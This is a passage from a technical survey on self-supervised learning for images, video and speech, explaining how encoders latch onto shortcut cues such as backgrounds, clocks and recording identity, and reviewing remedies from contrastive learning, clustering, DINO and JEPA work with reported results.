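Comparing small regions instead of whole frames can limit both kinds of cue. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) trained encoders on video games whose memory contains the true positions of objects, the score and the clock. Consecutive frames formed the positive pairs, and the negatives came from a mix of several plays. For each region of a frame, the encoder had to pick out the next frame by looking at one small region of each candidate, so a clock in one corner couldn't help with a region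 elsewhere.

Linear probes on the frozen encoders, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.88 in Breakout, compared with 0.51 for an untrained encoder, and 0.96 in Bowling, compared with 0.48. Display items such as the game score make up at most a quarter of the average in these two games, so the encoders must have represented objects as well.

### The width of the time window

If the positive frame is a twentieth of a second away, the two frames are nearly identical, and the encoder can match them by fine texture or the exact positions of edges. If it is a minute away, the subject, such as a dog, may have left, and the two frames may share only the wall behind it. Widening the time window from which positives are drawn weakens the fine-detail cues but strengthens the background cue.

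Jayaraman and Grauman recommend a window short enough that movements don't change what the frame shows, typically a second or less. Longer windows can work when the picture follows an object. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025) used video from head-mounted cameras, cropped around the point where the wearer was looking. It reports that a window of zero, in which both inputs come from the same frame, gave worse features than longer windows. The best window depended on the later task, with three seconds best for telling apart similar categories and individual objects, and two seconds for recognising scenes.

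Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, applied the same approach to about 3,600 hours of such video, with windows of one or three seconds depending on the network. With the three-second window, a linear probe correctly identified 80.1% of individual objects seen from different angles in the COIL100 collection, against 64.5% for an encoder trained on single whole frames. On ImageNet's categories, the two scored about the same, at 49.6% and 49.5%. The two encoders differ in both crop and window, so the gain on COIL100 isn't due to the window alone. The researchers attribute part of it to the crop, which cuts away background and favours whatever the person was looking at.

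### How few bits a shortcut needs

A cue needs to contain very little information, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the encoder must find the positive among 256 candidates, both members of each pair share a random $b$-bit code, and the encoder reads only that code. Candidates with the anchor's code all get the same high similarity, and the temperature is so low that the others get almost no probability.

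If $K$ negatives have the anchor's code by chance, the positive gets a probability of $1/(1+K)$, and the loss is $\ln(1+K)$. Each of the 255 negatives matches with probability $2^{-b}$, so $K$ averages $255/2^{b}$. The loss below is in nats.

| Bits in the code | Average accidental matches | Average loss | Anchors with no accidental match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 5.55 | 0% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 2.80 | 0% |
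| 8 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 37% |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 94% |

A 4-bit code removes half of the loss, an 8-bit code removes 90% and a 12-bit code removes 99%. With a 12-bit code, 94% of anchors have no accidental matches. These anchors have almost no loss left, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The encoder could still reduce the remaining 0.04 nats of loss by learning about objects, but the training signal for doing so is tiny.

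Backgrounds can easily supply this much information, since a background that identifies one of the roughly 240,000 training clips in Kinetics provides about 18 bits. If all 255 negatives come from the anchor's own video, a fixed background doesn't help identify the match, and the loss of a model that relies on it stays at 5.55. A clock in view would still reduce the loss to about 1.6 in an hour-long recording, because the position of its minute hand separates the frames into 60 groups.

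Adding negatives is of limited help, because each extra bit in the code doubles the number needed for the same number of accidental matches. A 12-bit code needs 4,096 negatives for an average of one match, and a 30-bit code needs more than a billion.

### Planted bits and digits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, ran a similar experiment with real training. They added channels to each picture beside the red, green and blue ones. Each added channel was all 0s or all 1s, and together these channels encoded a random number. They applied SimCLR's cropping and recolouring only to the colour channels, so both versions of a picture kept the same number.

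On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of a linear probe fell quickly as they added bits. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to reduce it to the level of an encoder that ignores the colour channels. The added information was slightly less than the number of bits, because two pictures sometimes got the same number. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

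The researchers call this feature suppression, where a model fails to learn one feature because an easier one already satisfies the objective. Other contrastive losses and larger batches didn't prevent it, and neither did MoCo, which stores embeddings from earlier batches as additional negatives. A lower temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when there were no added bits. BYOL, which predicts one embedding from another and has no negatives, also showed feature suppression in a preliminary test.

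In another experiment, they copied a handwritten digit onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digits they used across the dataset. The more digits they used, the more each one helped to identify its photograph. As the number grew, a probe became better at recognising digits, while accuracy on ImageNet's objects fell sharply. A network trained on ImageNet's labels kept nearly the same accuracy, so the drop wasn't caused by the digits covering the objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the small network that SimCLR adds on top of the encoder made almost no difference.

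Size matters as well. The researchers placed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide, kept one at 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table gives the accuracy of a probe for the small digit, for SimCLR at two temperatures:

| Width of the other digit | Trained on labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
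| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 pixels | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, the encoder retains almost nothing about the small digit once the large one is three times as wide. The lower temperature delays this loss but doesn't prevent it. Accuracy on the large digit never falls below 97.7%. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these images are artificial, but a dancer in front of a wall is much like the small digit.

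### Backgrounds in real video

*PreViTS* (Chen, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) is designed to stop encoders from matching two clips of a video by their background. It finds the most prominent object in the first frame and tracks it through the video without human labels. It then takes both clips from stretches where the object is visible and crops them so that the object fills enough of the picture. An additional loss penalises the encoder when a map of the regions that made the two embeddings similar differs from the object's outline.

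After pretraining on Kinetics, changing only the choice of clips raised action recognition accuracy on UCF101 from 87.6% to 89.1%, and adding the extra loss raised it to 91.8%. The tracker ensures that both clips show the object, so they can be far apart in a ten-second video. An encoder trained on clips from any two moments scored 73.0 at finding objects in photographs, compared with 67.5 when both clips came from the same moment. For action recognition, the difference was only 0.2 points.

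To test for reliance on the background, the researchers used videos of 21 actions in which the outline of the person was known. They trained each network further on action labels, then altered the test videos:

| Test videos | Standard contrastive pretraining | PreViTS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Person on black | 20.9% | 27.8% |
| Background with the person blacked out | 35.2% | 33.7% |
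| Person on a background from the same action | 40.7% | 48.0% |
| Person on a background from a random action | 30.3% | 35.9% |

Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. After standard pretraining, the network recognised more actions from the background alone than from the person alone, which is good evidence that it relied on the background. Some of that reliance may come from the later training on labels, since many actions have a typical setting.

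The evidence that PreViTS reduces this reliance is weaker. Accuracy on the person alone rose by 6.9 points, but accuracy on the background alone fell by only 1.5 points and was still higher than accuracy on the person. Replacing a fitting background with a random one lowered the PreViTS network's accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 10.4 for the standard network. The method improved the encoder's representation of people, but the encoder seems to have used the background about as much as before.

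A more direct approach is to change the background within the positive pair. Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging*, separate the moving part of a clip using differences between frames and the colours of the regions that move. They paste it onto another video:

$$X_{\text{merge}} = X \otimes M + Y \otimes (1 - M)$$

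Here $X$ is the original clip, $Y$ is a clip from another video, and the mask $M$ is 1 in the half of the picture most likely to belong to the moving object and 0 elsewhere. $\otimes$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The merged clip and another clip from the original video form the positive pair, so their backgrounds no longer match.

Pasting in backgrounds from other videos raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.2% on UCF101 and from 45.5% to 52.6% on HMDB51. Cutting and pasting might help simply by making the training images more varied, so the researchers repeated the procedure with backgrounds from the same video. Accuracy then rose only to 77.4% and 47.6%. About 70% of the gain on each dataset therefore depended on using a different video's background, the clearest evidence that the model had been using the background as a shortcut.

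The pasted region can contain its own movement, which Ding and colleagues consider necessary. If every new background were motionless, the encoder could find the foreground by checking which pixels move, without learning how they move. Their method works less well when the camera moves or when the object and the background have similar colours.

An earlier result from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, seems to contradict this one. They blended one still frame into every frame of a clip, at a strength of up to 30%, and used the blended and original clips as a positive pair. Blending in a frame from another video raised accuracy on UCF101 from 72.7% to 77.4%, but using one from the same video raised it to 82.4%.

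Wang and colleagues argue that the encoder learns to discard the background because it has to disregard the added frame. With a fixed camera, however, blending the frames leaves a wall unchanged, so the encoder could still use the wall to match the clips. Blending also fades the moving person and leaves a faint still copy behind. This might make the person's static appearance a less reliable cue, but no experiment tests that explanation.

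Their other results do suggest that the encoder gained information about movement. On Diving48, a collection of competition dives whose type is hard to tell from the setting, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Ding and colleagues reached 72.9% with the same type of network, also pretrained on Kinetics. Wang and colleagues found that actions recognisable from a single frame improved least, with a correlation of −0.48 across the 51 actions of HMDB51. However, they measured improvement relative to starting accuracy, and actions that start with high accuracy have less room to improve.

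Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem because the same cue raises scores on them. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) studied models trained with labels and found that relying on the background raised accuracy on Kinetics but lowered it on Mimetics, where people mime actions outside their usual settings.

### Equal losses with and without a feature

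*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) asks whether training longer, with more negatives, would force an encoder to learn every feature. It defines a feature as suppressed if the encoder's embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and as distinguished if inputs with different values of the feature never share an embedding.

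They proved that, for any single feature, an encoder that suppresses it and one that distinguishes it can both reach the minimum InfoNCE loss. For example, suppose images have two features, colour and shape, which vary independently, and each varies evenly enough to spread embeddings uniformly over all directions. An encoder that records only colour gives both members of a pair the same embedding and spreads different pictures evenly. An encoder that records only shape does the same, so both reach the minimum loss.

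The proof assumes infinitely many negatives and perfectly even features. It shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is present, but it doesn't show how often training suppresses one. To find out what happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better on colour but worse on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with overlaid digits, those with a lower loss were better at recognising digits but worse at recognising objects. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would have favoured the simpler feature in both cases.

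### Harder negatives and their price

A hard negative is one that the encoder currently represents as similar to the anchor. Emphasising hard negatives should make the encoder learn new differences. Robinson and colleagues emphasised them both by sampling them more often and by lowering the temperature. The encoders became better at shape and texture but worse at colour.

This can happen because, as they also proved, every encoder that minimises the loss (again with infinitely many negatives) suppresses any feature shared by the anchor, the positive and all the negatives. In video, training only with negatives that have the anchor's background therefore removes information about the background from the embedding, and training only with negatives that show the same dog removes information about the dog. Mixing negatives from the same video with negatives from other videos avoids this extreme,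 but the proportion then affects which features the encoder keeps.

The trade-off isn't always visible. In the experiment with two digits, a lower temperature greatly improved accuracy on the small digit and reduced accuracy on the large one by at most about a point. This may be because the encoder had enough capacity for both digits and the large one remained useful.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder without choosing different negatives. It shifts the positive's embedding away from the anchor's and the negatives' embeddings towards it. For a similarity $s^{+}$ to the positive and $s_{i}^{-}$ to negative $i$, the changed loss is

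$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{e^{(s^{+} - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+} - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{(s_{i}^{-} + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so that the encoder keeps its existing features while it looks for others. In the first section's InfoNCE example with three negatives, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.007, so a pair that had nearly stopped contributing to training contributes about seven times as much.

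The method improved probe accuracy on colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures tested. On photographs the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1% on a set of 100 ImageNet categories. The proof about equal losses also still applies. With infinitely many negatives, the shift only adds a constant, $2\varepsilon/\tau$, to the loss, so an encoder that suppresses a feature can still reach the minimum. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds with a limited number of negatives.

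### Reconstruction and newer remedies

An encoder whose output is used to rebuild the whole picture has to capture more than the first cue that identifies the picture. Chen, Luo and Li tested this with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Their random bits harmed the autoencoder far less than they harmed SimCLR.

But reconstruction favours whatever covers many pixels. In the Atari tests, Anand and colleagues' variational autoencoder scored 0.57 on Breakout, compared with 0.51 for an untrained encoder and 0.88 for their contrastive method. On Freeway it scored 0.01, while the untrained encoder scored 0.50. A ball or a small car adds little to the reconstruction error, so a network can leave it out. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that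 reconstruction makes encoders store redundant details such as exact positions and colours. Adding an autoencoder to contrastive learning protected some features and harmed others in earlier work cited by Robinson and colleagues.

Newer proposals mostly change how the loss spreads the embeddings. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes feature suppression to the part of the loss that pushes embeddings apart, since a single evenly distributed feature can satisfy it. It proposes matching the two sets of embeddings more loosely, using unbalanced optimal transport. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) treats contrastive learning as reducing many dimensions to a few informative ones. It tests the resulting encoder on diagnosing a form of leukaemia from the blood smears of patients held out of training. This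 kind of test is more informative than a lower training loss, because the diagnosis depends on features that the loss alone might let the encoder drop.

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on sound embeddings, points out that such remedies change only the loss or the choice of negatives and keep the dataset fixed. It instead examines how the training data affects what an encoder learns to distinguish. For video, one could film many actions in the same room, so that the room no longer identifies the clip.

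## Time segments and clusters used as labels

In contrastive learning on video, time determines which frames form a pair. With pseudo-labels, the network learns to predict each frame's time segment or cluster. An encoder trained on either kind of label can learn image content, or only which recording or minute a frame comes from.

### Naming the time segment

In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) trained a network to predict which time segment a single data point came from.

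Suppose two microphones in a kitchen pick up a fridge and a tap. Only the tap is loud in minute 2, and both are loud in minute 4. To tell these minutes apart, the network has to detect the fridge, although each microphone records only a mixture of the two sounds.

Hyvärinen and Morioka proved a general version of this. They assume that $n$ independent hidden sources $s_{1}$ to $s_{n}$ produce the data $x_{t} = f(s_{t})$, where the mixing function $f$ is smooth, invertible and the same throughout. In segment $\tau$, source $i$ has the probability density

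$$\log p_{\tau}(s_{i}) = \lambda_{i}(\tau)\, q(s_{i}) - \log Z(\lambda_{i}(\tau))$$

Here $q$ is a fixed function, $\lambda_{i}(\tau)$ is a number that changes from segment to segment, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $q(s) = -s^{2}/2$, each source follows a bell curve whose width depends on $\lambda_{i}(\tau)$.

The sources must also vary in sufficiently different ways. Formally, the matrix of the differences $\lambda_{i}(\tau) - \lambda_{i}(1)$, with a row for each segment and a column for each source, must have rank $n$. This rules out two sources that always grow louder and quieter in proportion, and it requires at least $n+1$ segments. Finally, the embedding must have $n$ numbers, and training must find the best possible classifier, which takes unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Then the embedding $h(x_{t})$ satisfies

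$$q(s_{t}) = A\,h(x_{t}) + d$$

where $q(s_{t})$ lists the values of $q$ for all sources, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $d$ is a constant vector.

The proof starts from the classifier's score for a segment, which at the optimum equals $\log p_{\tau}(x) - \log p_{1}(x)$ if all segments are equally long. The effect of $f$ is the same in both terms and cancels, which leaves the sum of $[\lambda_{i}(\tau) - \lambda_{i}(1)]\, q(s_{i})$ over all sources, plus a constant. Each segment gives one such equation, and the rank condition ensures that they can be solved for the values of $q$.

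The embedding therefore contains a linear mixture of the values $q(s)$ instead of the sources $s$ themselves. Linear independent component analysis, a standard method for separating signals, can undo the mixing, but the sign of each source is lost if $q$ is a square. The researchers prove that the sign is recoverable in principle for such functions, leaving only a monotonic distortion of each source, but they warn that their procedure may be very difficult to use. In simulations with 20 sources, their method recovered the values of $q$ reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while three other methods failed.

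### Clocks, drift and differences between sessions

The theorem does not guarantee that the sources are useful. If a sensor's baseline drifts during the recording, the drift is another source that varies with time. When the drift is slight, its values in different segments overlap, so the best classifier still needs the other sources to tell the segments apart.

An on-screen clock breaks the theorem's assumptions. Under the formula above, every value of a source has some probability in every segment, but a clock time such as 14:05 appears in only one. The network can identify every segment from the clock alone, which brings the loss to zero and leaves no training signal to learn anything else. A strong drift has almost the same effect, and in both cases the training accuracy looks excellent.

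Hyvärinen and Morioka had a related problem with recordings of the brain's magnetic field from nine volunteers. When they trained one classifier to distinguish all segments from all sessions, the network mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. They therefore gave each session its own final classifier and shared only the encoder, so that no classifier had to tell sessions apart. This doesn't remove drift within a session.

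### Five-minute segments of a child's life

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) applied the idea to video from head cameras worn by three young children, training a separate network for each child. They used 288-second segments and cropped out the time stamps printed at the bottom of some videos.

The networks assigned 80% to 85% of training frames to the right segment. One child's 221 hours contain about 2,760 such segments, so random guessing would almost never be right. But the cameras recorded only an hour or two a week, and a room or a parent's shirt could narrow down the possible segments considerably.

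To test whether the frozen embeddings captured image content, the researchers trained linear classifiers on them to recognise 26 categories in one child's recordings. Pretraining on segments gave better results than two contrastive methods, including one that used each frame's immediate neighbours as positives. An untrained network did poorly.

This test is weaker than it looks because an encoder that recorded only the segment number could often give the right category. The child tends to look at the same things for a while, and a test frame could have several training frames from its own 288-second segment, even in the harder version, which kept one frame every ten seconds.

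A test on separate videos of toys is more convincing. The linear classifier learned 12 categories from 27 toys each and was tested on three new toys per category. The segment-trained encoders still did reasonably well, so they had learned more than how to place the child's frames in time. Maps of the regions that the classifier used for "cat" usually extended beyond the cat, which suggests that it also relied on the surroundings.

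Fixed-length segments have another drawback. If the child is in the kitchen on Monday and again on Thursday, the two visits get different labels, and the network has to find something that distinguishes them. *Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) instead chooses segment boundaries so that the frames within each segment have similar embeddings. A new segment gets an old segment's label if their average embeddings are similar enough, so the network no longer has to distinguish the two kitchen visits. However, the labels now depend partly on the encoder, so if it mainly represents backgrounds, the labels will group segments by background too.

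### Training on cluster numbers

Clustering gives the encoder even more influence over its own labels. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepCluster, which repeats three steps. The encoder computes an embedding for every picture, k-means sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters, and the network trains to predict each picture's cluster number. K-means looks for the cluster centres and assignments that minimise

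$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert z_{n} - c_{y_{n}} \rVert^{2}$$

where $z_{n}$ is the embedding of picture $n$ and $c_{y_{n}}$ is the centre of its cluster.

The encoder starts with random weights, but even random features contain a weak signal, which DeepCluster builds on. Caron and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a classifier on top of a random AlexNet was 12% accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

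The loop has two well-known trivial solutions. In the first, all pictures end up in one cluster, so every label is the same. Caron and colleagues prevent this by moving the centre of an empty cluster next to that of a randomly chosen non-empty one and dividing the non-empty cluster's pictures between the two. *FGDCC* (2025), a method for classifying plants, still uses this remedy. In the second, one cluster holds nearly all the pictures, so a network that always predicts that cluster has a low loss. Sampling equally often from every cluster during training removes that advantage.

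Preventing empty or dominant clusters does not stop the clusters from corresponding to source videos. If a collection has 1,000 equally long videos and 1,000 clusters, each video can have its own cluster without any cluster being empty or dominant.

Repeated training could reinforce such clusters. Misra and colleagues found that even a randomly initialised encoder retrieves near-duplicates from the same recording, so the first clusters may partly group frames by recording. Training on those cluster numbers teaches the encoder to use whatever distinguishes the recordings, such as wall colour. The embeddings of frames from one recording then become more similar, and the next clustering separates the recordings more cleanly. The loss falls and the labels become more stable, as they would if the encoder were learning about objects.

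This follows from how the loop works, but the DeepCluster experiments used photographs and don't test it. Random crops and colour changes can weaken the effect by making some cues unreliable. Using fewer clusters than videos forces some videos to share a cluster, but they may share it because their backgrounds look alike.

Clustering tends to group videos by setting. *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations via Dense Trajectory Clustering* (2020) reports clusters of swimming pools, grass fields, vehicles and backyards. When its method also used the paths of moving points, the clusters mostly followed motion, such as hands moving back and forth or people turning. Coskun, Zareian and colleagues (2022) add optical flow in *GOCA* because clustering by the most prominent visual features often fails for video. A cluster of swimming pools can contain many recordings, so these results show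 reliance on the setting but not necessarily on the individual video.

### Comparing labels with recording, time and content

Normalised mutual information (NMI) can separate these possibilities. It measures how much two sets of labels for the same frames have in common. Caron and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A; B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

The entropy $H(A) = -\sum_{a} p(a) \log_{2} p(a)$ is the uncertainty about a frame's label in $A$, and $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between the two sets of labels. NMI is 0 if the two sets are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

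To look for a time shortcut, one computes the normalized mutual information (NMI) of the clusters separately with the recording, the time bin, and a content label such as the action. In an invented example, four fixed cameras each film a different room for a day, which is divided into four equal time bins. Each of four activities fills one bin in every room, at a different time in each room. Any two of room, time bin and activity are therefore independent, and each of the three has an entropy of 2 bits.

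| Invented labels | Number of labels | NMI with recording | NMI with time bin | NMI with activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clustering | 4 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Tenth clustering | 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clustering from a different encoder | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| One label per time segment of each recording | 16 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the first clustering, five eighths of each cluster's frames come from one room and one eighth from each of the others. Knowing the cluster lowers the uncertainty about the room from 2 bits to 1.55, so the mutual information is 0.45 bits and the NMI is 0.45/2, or 0.23. By the tenth clustering, the loop has raised one room's share of each cluster to 92.5%, and the slight match with activity, the property the clusters were meant to capture, has disappeared.

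The last row shows why the number of labels matters. Each of the 16 labels stands for one room at one time, so it also determines the activity, and all three scores are 2/√(2·4), or 0.71. The room can be predicted perfectly from the label, but the score is below 1 because each room has several labels. NMI equals 1 only if each set of labels is predictable from the other, although Caron and colleagues write that one direction is enough.

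For the same reason, the check can't be run on time-segment labels, which are defined by time. Instead, one can cluster the frozen encoder's embeddings of new recordings and compare those clusters with the three properties. NMI is above zero by chance when there are many clusters and few frames. Repeating the calculation with the cluster numbers shuffled across frames gives a baseline.

Papers normalise the mutual information differently. *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* (2020) divides it by the average of the two entropies, which would give 0.67 for the last row. *HuBERT* (2021) divides it by the entropy of the property of interest alone, which would give 1.00. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

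A high NMI with time can occur without a shortcut, because content can also change with time. *Revealing the ecological content of long-duration audio-recordings of the environment* sorts outdoor sound into 60 clusters, one of which peaks every morning because it contains the dawn chorus of birds. *Visualization and quantification of coral reef soundscapes using CoralSoundExplorer software* reports a cluster of reef recordings in which 98.40% of the sounds come from one site. That site had boats, so the cluster may reflect a real difference in sound, a difference between recorders, or both. Recordings of the same sounds at several sites, or of different sounds at one site, would help distinguish these explanations.

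### Measurements in video and speech

Video researchers usually compare clusters with action labels, not with the source recording. *Self-supervised Video Representation Learning with Cross-Stream Prototypical Contrasting* (2021), for example, forms 101 clusters to match the 101 actions in UCF101 and reports their NMI with those actions.

On UCF101, grouping clips by source recording can by itself raise the NMI between clusters and action labels, because each action's clips are divided into 25 groups, each taken from one long video. If each of 101 clusters contained 25 randomly chosen groups, the NMI with the action labels would be about 0.34, assuming groups of equal size. Researchers could also report the NMI between the clusters and the source recordings.

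*Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2019) trains a video encoder using sound clusters as labels and an audio encoder using video clusters as labels. A silent on-screen clock can't directly influence the sound clusters, but the hum or echo of a room can still identify a recording. The purest video clusters matched a single action in only 36% to 37% of cases. The other cases aren't necessarily errors, since one of these clusters combined the related actions of scuba diving and feeding fish.

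Speech researchers have directly measured how closely clusters match an unwanted property, the speaker. HuBERT learns by predicting the cluster numbers of hidden stretches of speech. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) sorts HuBERT's embeddings into 100 clusters and scores them with V-measure, a form of NMI. The clusters scored 45.48 out of 100 for matching the speech sound and only 1.41 for matching the speaker.

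The result was very different for SD-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that other researchers had trained further to assign one category to each whole utterance. Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues (2026) found in *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* that knowing the category removed 61% of the uncertainty about who was speaking. The two studies normalise their scores differently, and chance agreement may account for some of the 61%, but the difference in formulas is not enough to explain the gap.

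Komatsu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how much audio each label covers. A voice stays the same throughout an utterance, but the speech sounds change many times a second, so one label for the whole utterance favours the voice. For the same reason, one label for a whole video would favour the background.

To fix this, they change the pitch and resonances of the voice in one copy of the recording and train the network to match that copy's embeddings to those of the original, in chunks of about two seconds. The two copies then contain the same words in different voices. The new model found syllable boundaries better than earlier methods did.

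### How the DINO encoders limit the problem

Meta's DINO image encoders also train on cluster-like labels. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre et al., 2025) traces DINO back to DeepCluster through SwAV, which updates its clusters during training instead of stopping to run k-means. In DINO, a teacher network assigns each picture to a mixture of learned categories, and a student network predicts that mixture from a different crop of the picture. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student.

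Several methods keep the categories balanced. *Investigating Self-Supervised Methods for Label-Efficient Learning* (2024) compares centring, which DINO uses, with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm from SwAV and a loss that rewards varied assignments. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores to keep one category from scoring highest for every picture. Sinkhorn–Knopp rescales the assignments until all categories get roughly equal shares. Like DeepCluster's remedies, these methods address trivial solutions but still allow balanced clusters that follow the recording.

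In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) avoid most time shortcuts through their choice of data. They train on crops of single pictures, so the task never rewards the network for matching two moments. They used clusters of DINOv2 embeddings to select 1.689 billion pictures from about 17 billion on Instagram, covering different visual concepts evenly. In a shorter training run, their full data mixture scored 87.0 on iNaturalist, a test of recognising species, compared with 70.1 for unselected pictures. Selection therefore improved the score, but this result doesn't show that it removes a shortcut. The mixture also includes sequences of street photographs, which the categories could still group by street.

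The protection is weaker when DINO trains on continuous video. In *VINO*, Yeom, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that in footage from someone walking through a city, the façades and pavements are easier to predict than the people and objects. In their method, the teacher receives only the foreground objects, while the student receives one object with its background. To match the teacher, the student has to ignore the background. The method needs a separate program to outline the objects.

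Darcet and colleagues found a problem similar to the time shortcut in still images. Their network predicts the clusters of hidden patches, and the clusters began to encode where a patch was in the image instead of what it showed. In the extreme case, the loss reaches zero and the encoder learns nothing useful. They prevented this by running Sinkhorn–Knopp separately for each position, which forces every cluster to appear about equally often at every position, so a patch's cluster carries almost no information about its position.

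A newer method, JEM, builds a similar safeguard into its loss. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, calculate for each patch position $\ell$

$$\hat{I}_{\ell} = H(\bar{q}_{\ell}) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_{i,\ell})$$

where $q_{i,\ell}$ is the network's distribution over categories for picture $i$ and $\bar{q}_{\ell}$ is the average over $N$ pictures. Training rewards a high value. If the category depended only on position, all pictures would have the same distribution at $\ell$, and the value would be zero.

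The same idea could work for video by balancing the clusters separately within each recording or time bin. This would suit the invented example with four rooms, because every activity takes up a quarter of each recording. But if only one recording in a collection shows a swimming pool, balancing would spread its nearly identical frames over all the clusters, and the encoder would have to learn differences that don't matter.

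## Predicting the next embedding: fixed backgrounds that crowd out moving objects

Time segments and clusters give a network an explicit label for every frame. A JEPA has only other embeddings to predict. On video, its encoder $f$ turns each frame $x_{t}$ into an embedding, from which a predictor $g$ estimates the embedding of the next frame. If the recording includes actions, such as a robot's motor commands, the predictor also receives the current action $a_{t}$. Training lowers

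$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_{t}), a_{t}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^{2} + \lambda\, R(f(x_{t}))$$

The first part is the average squared prediction error, $R$ is a penalty against collapse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

A JEPA trained this way can serve as a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will respond to actions. A planning program can then use it to compare many sequences of actions without carrying them out.

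A network that predicts pixels has to account for everything in the next frame, because the frame itself is the target. In a JEPA, the encoder produces both the target and the predictor's input. If it leaves a ferry out of both, the ferry's movements no longer cause prediction errors. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, including irrelevant details like ripples on the water. But a fixed background, such as a quay wall, is even easier to predict than the ferry and can take up the embedding's limited capacity.

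### A moving dot over noise

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal, Jyothir S V and colleagues, 2022) tests this with simple videos of a blurred dot moving around a square. Each video has 17 frames of 28×28 pixels, and the model receives the 16 movements between frames as actions.

The researchers overlaid the frames with either random pixel noise or small photographs. This background either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a sequence and differed between sequences. A factor $\alpha$ set the brightness of the background relative to the dot, with $\alpha = 1$ making their brightest possible pixels equal.

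They pretrained on one million sequences, froze the network, and trained a linear probe on 300,000 sequences to read the dot's position. In the test on 10,000 sequences, the encoder received only the first frame of each. The predictor computed the later embeddings from the actions, and the probe read the dot's position from them. A good score therefore requires the encoder to record the dot's position and the predictor to update it correctly.

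Two of the networks were JEPAs with different protections against collapse. One used VICReg, which penalises embeddings that vary too little or repeat the same information, and the other used SimCLR's contrastive loss. The researchers compared them with a network that reconstructs each frame's pixels, and with inverse dynamics, in which a linear layer predicts the action from the embeddings of two consecutive frames. A network trained directly on the dot's position showed the best achievable score, while an untrained network and a constant guess of the centre served as baselines. The researchers tuned every method separately for each type and level of noise.

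Every method located the dot when there was no background or the background changed at every frame, but both JEPAs failed when the background was fixed. Reconstruction did well in all conditions up to $\alpha = 1.5$, and inverse dynamics did well throughout. The changing and fixed backgrounds were equally bright, so the JEPAs can't have failed just because the noise hid the dot.

With settings tuned on clean videos, reconstruction failed when the noise was changing random pixels, while the JEPAs still handled it. The JEPAs therefore left out unpredictable detail, as intended.

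### How copying the noise brings the loss to zero

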